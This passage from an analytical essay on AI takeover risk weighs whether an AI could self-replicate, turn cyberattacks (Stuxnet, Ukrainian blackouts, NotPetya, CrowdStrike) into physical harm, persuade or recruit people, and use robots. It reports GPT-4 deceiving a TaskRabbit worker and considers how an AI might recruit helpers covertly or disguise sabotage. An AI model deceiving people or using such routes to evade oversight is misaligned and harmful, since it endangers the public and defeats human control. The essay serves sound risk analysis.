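In November, Anthropic delayed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay gives the company more time to improve its security and training methods. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest period in Amodei's botnet forecast, and the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already has or those of its competitors. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of concerns about cybersecurity. A delay like that can give defenders a head start if they use it and no comparable model comes out in the meantime.

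Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which should prevent models from again acting on real websites during tests that were supposed to have a connection. Someone could still leave a connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests, and agents that work for customers often need the internet to be useful.

Amodei has also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Laws could cover developers that make no voluntary promises, but a national law would not bind developers abroad. It also couldn't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

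The companies' formal safety policies, however, now give less weight to autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's original policy treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model. These changes are odd when the companies are also warning the public about persistent botnets, though there may be good reasons for them, since a model can be dangerous without being able to copy itself.

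If replicators did spread, internet providers, cloud companies and device makers would be mostly responsible for removing them. Anthropic advises people to make their systems harder to enter, but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Preparing would include agreeing on who may disconnect a customer with an infected device, and who pays to replace a device that its maker no longer updates.

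## Whether control of computers turns into physical harm

An AI that nobody could remove from the world's television boxes would still have to turn its control of computers, or its influence over people, into physical power. Nobody has been able to test this third premise with a superhuman AI. But governments have sabotaged machinery through computers since the late 2000s, and companies have caused a good deal of damage by accident, so there is a record of how much digital failures can affect the physical world.

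### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, is the best-known case of software breaking machines. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. At first they called Stuxnet only a possible cause, but two months later they were more confident. Dawn reports their estimate that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of the Natanz plant's 9,000 centrifuges and delayed the plant's expansion.

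Hundreds of replacement centrifuges arrived soon after the Stuxnet attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Iranian nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet'*. Iran Times quotes Albright and his co-authors as finding that the attack did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. But they added that the loss of centrifuges may have mattered more than it seems, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total and had already lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns.

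Stuxnet reached the control computers at Natanz even though they were not connected to the internet, so keeping equipment offline, as Steckler says armed forces mostly do, doesn't protect it completely. But Stuxnet took years of work and the resources of states, and it broke centrifuges but didn't let the attackers use them.

In December 2015, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, puts the loss at about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption. Workers restored power within six hours by switching to manual control, but Tripwire quotes American investigators who found the three electricity companies still working under constraints the following year. All three had discovered the intruders months before the blackout but neither reported them nor acted, much like the OpenAI staff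 who let their test continue.

A year later the same group cut about 200 megawatts of power in Kyiv, roughly a fifth of the city's nighttime use, according to International Business Times UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Engineers again switched to manual control, this time restoring power in only 75 minutes.

Maschmeyer writes that the hackers' software could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting a few days, but they made a basic mistake. Marina Krotofil, who helped investigate, said the attack was not meant to be large but that the attackers "couldn't achieve all their goals" (Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*). A Ukrainian security specialist told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up at some point". An AI that made fewer mistakes might have done more harm, so the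 short blackout is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike accident

NotPetya, a self-spreading program that the Russian military released in June 2017, did far more damage than the power cuts. It erased the data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reached organisations in 65 countries. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", as quoted by CNN (2018). Maschmeyer estimates that it cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP that year.

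NotPetya's physical effects came mostly through logistics. Ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya* puts the total damage at an estimated $10 billion. During the ten days Maersk took to rebuild its network, its staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email and kept records on paper, which was slow and expensive but kept some goods moving.

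The largest of these events by number of computers was the faulty security update that CrowdStrike sent out by accident on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the world's total according to Communications of the ACM. The crashes grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, took down emergency phone lines in several American states.

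In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them, about a third. They identified 239 affected services that dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. Tully and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the patients, so their study doesn't show whether anyone died as a result.

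More than 97% of the affected software was running again within five days, CBS News reports. Somebody had to repair each computer in person. If that took 15 minutes per machine, the whole job required about 2.1 million hours of work, or 53,000 people working for a week. Repairing every Windows machine in the world the same way would have required more than five million people working for a week. Recovery by hand works well as long as enough people are available to do it, as they were in 2024.

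### Speed, damage and control

Maschmeyer's explanation for the modest results of most cyberattacks is a "trilemma". Attackers want to act quickly, to cause severe or widespread effects, and to stay in control of what happens, and improving one of these usually costs them something on the others. His estimates of how long the operations took to prepare are striking beside the time it took to undo them:

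| Operation | Preparation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Months, with replacement machines |
| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | 19 months | 6 hours |
| Ukrainian power cut, 2016 | 31 months | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | 10 days for Maersk's network |

NotPetya's makers built it quickly and it spread very widely, but they lost control of it, and it even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Later in 2017, the same group tried a more controlled version, which took a year to prepare and affected only about 200 targets.

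Maschmeyer wrote in Lawfare that most computer systems are not designed to cause physical damage or bodily harm. An attacker who takes over an office network gets payroll files and email. To cause physical harm, the attacker has to find the much smaller number of computers that control heavy, hot or moving equipment.

The trilemma might constrain a superhuman AI less than it constrains human hackers. The AI could think faster than a team of hackers, and the millions of copies Karnofsky describes could prepare attacks on many targets at once. But much of the preparation in Ukraine went into learning how particular electricity companies worked, and an AI probably couldn't learn this much faster than the information came in. Each extra target also adds a chance that someone may notice. Losing control would be a bigger problem for an AI than it was for Russia, because an attack that spread too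 far could cut off the AI's own electricity.

Cyberattacks can also do damage without giving the attacker political power. Between 2014 and 2017 Russia took Crimea and part of the Donbas region, and Maschmeyer finds that cyber operations played no role in these gains, which depended on soldiers and local supporters. Of the five operations he studied, only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, and the country still kept moving towards the European Union. Russia gained little political advantage from its hackers even with an army to back them up, so an AI without an army would presumably find coercion harder still.

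These events are somewhat reassuring, because none came close to threatening humanity and people got things working again every time, often by going back to switches and paper. But each attack had a limited aim, the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, and no superhuman system directed any of them. The past record shows what a few dozen skilled people with restricted goals could do. A more capable attacker could do at least as much, but we can learn little from the record about how much more.

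Utilities may also be losing the ability to fall back on manual control. Maschmeyer describes the Ukrainian installations as Soviet-era plants whose workers still knew how to run them by hand. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to encourage replacing such workers with AI. If utilities did so, the effects of a similar attack could last much longer.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in mid-November 2026 made many people suspect that something of this kind had begun. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages within days.

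Nobody has produced evidence that an AI or an attacker caused any of the outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved. It also reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own outage, which it traced to a defect in an earlier network fix. Somebody broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but this seems to have been unrelated.

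AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after AI had helped find flaws in it. Defenders can cause small outages when they rush to fix flaws that AI finds. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, thinks AI is not yet as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them, which would keep defenders under pressure to rush.

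Cotra's worry that staff could mistake sabotage for sloppiness applies here too, because an AI's first attempts could look like another bad update. Investigators found the causes of most of the November outages fairly quickly, but nobody had tried to disguise those faults.

### From changing an opinion to getting help

Several of the main arguments depend on an AI's ability to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults that measured part of that ability. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

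The conversations about politics lasted nine minutes on average, and their effects were substantial for such a short time. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved average agreement by almost 12 points out of 100. Grok-3, a larger model, moved it by about 9. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The persuasive effects grew slowly with model size, though. Models trained with ten times as much compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a thousand times as much compute would add only about five points. Some other changes did more. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and further training for persuasion raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one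 point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The results are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't become enormously better at persuasion than to Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. But the newest models in the study date from early 2025, and a straight line fitted to the results can't show whether a superhuman AI would discover methods that none of the models had.

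In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found effects in a similar range around real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

Persuading a study participant to move an opinion slider by ten points is very different from persuading someone to give dangerous help. Moving the slider takes a minute and carries no risk, and the participant may have had no strong view to begin with. Someone who lets an intruder into a power station risks prison, has to act at a particular time, and must keep quiet before and afterwards. The participants in these studies had also agreed to talk to an AI, and most had no reason to suspect it of planning anything.

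However, an AI would need to persuade only a small fraction of the people it contacted. If it contacted ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help with something plainly criminal, it would have 100 helpers. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach to the police, they would have 10,000 reports. Recruiting on that scale would make it very hard to stay hidden, so an AI would do better to choose a few people carefully or ask for help that seemed innocent.

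### People who have worked for AI agents

The documented cases involve requests that look innocent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes one from testing before the model's release in 2023. Evaluators had GPT-4 get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, with a puzzle of the kind websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and he helped. The evaluators had guided the model and handled parts of the exchange for it, so the case is better evidence that a model could deceive a stranger into doing a small favour than that it could act independently.

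In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to do the physical work, such as filling the shelves. The staff did this work knowing that the requests came from an AI. Claude lost money, let customers talk it into discounts, and at one point said it would deliver goods in person.

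People will carry out physical tasks for an AI, at least when the tasks are legal and dull and someone they trust has set up the arrangement. Most employees of large companies already take instructions from software about which parcel to fetch or where to drive next.

An AI could in principle get people to help with a harmful project by dividing it into jobs that look harmless. Criminals and intelligence services have long used unwitting helpers. Organising such work is difficult, because somebody has to notice when a job goes wrong, and the workers see details that the organiser doesn't. Claude had trouble keeping a snack shop solvent even with willing staff. Models have become much more capable since then, and a superhuman one would manage people far better, but nothing close to an AI directing a group of people against everyone else's interests has been recorded.

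### Robots and automated laboratories

An AI that could use robots would depend less on people. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots working in factories in 2024, roughly one for every thousand working-age people. Karnofsky's 320 million copies would outnumber these robots by nearly 70 to one. Amazon said in 2025 that it had put its millionth robot into its warehouses, so one company's software already coordinates a very large fleet.

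The Federation counts robots whether or not they are connected to a network, so its total doesn't show how many an intruder could reach. Factories often link robots to an internal network so that managers can monitor and update them, and an intruder might reach some of them through other computers on that network. Other robots run the same program for years with no outside connection.

Taking control of a robot would also give an AI limited physical power. A typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor that welds or lifts the same kind of part all day. An intruder could stop it or make it injure someone nearby, but couldn't send it out of the building. It also depends on people to install it, bring it materials, change its tools and repair it. Warehouse robots can move around, but mostly on floors laid out for them. More general-purpose robots would change this, and companies are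 trying hard to build them.

Automated laboratories bring AI closer to making new things. They are hard to count because the term covers anything from a single machine that measures out liquids to a building where robots run whole experiments. In *Nature* in 2023, Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned well-known chemical reactions and carried them out on robotic equipment. The model made the decisions, but people still moved the sample plates between machines.

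Some laboratories now need less human help, and a few companies run experiments that customers order over the internet. Staff still stock the chemicals, clean up and deal with breakdowns, and the owners can check who is ordering what. People who worry about an AI takeover often name biology as their main concern here, and RAND's researchers could not rule out disease as an extinction threat.

The number of robots is growing, but much more slowly than a program can be copied. The number in factories grew by about 9% in 2024, and at that rate it would double every eight years. Demand would rise if AI made robots more useful, and robot makers could then expand production much faster, as Ukraine's drone makers did. Until then, an AI would need human workers to build or repair anything substantial, and those workers could stop working.
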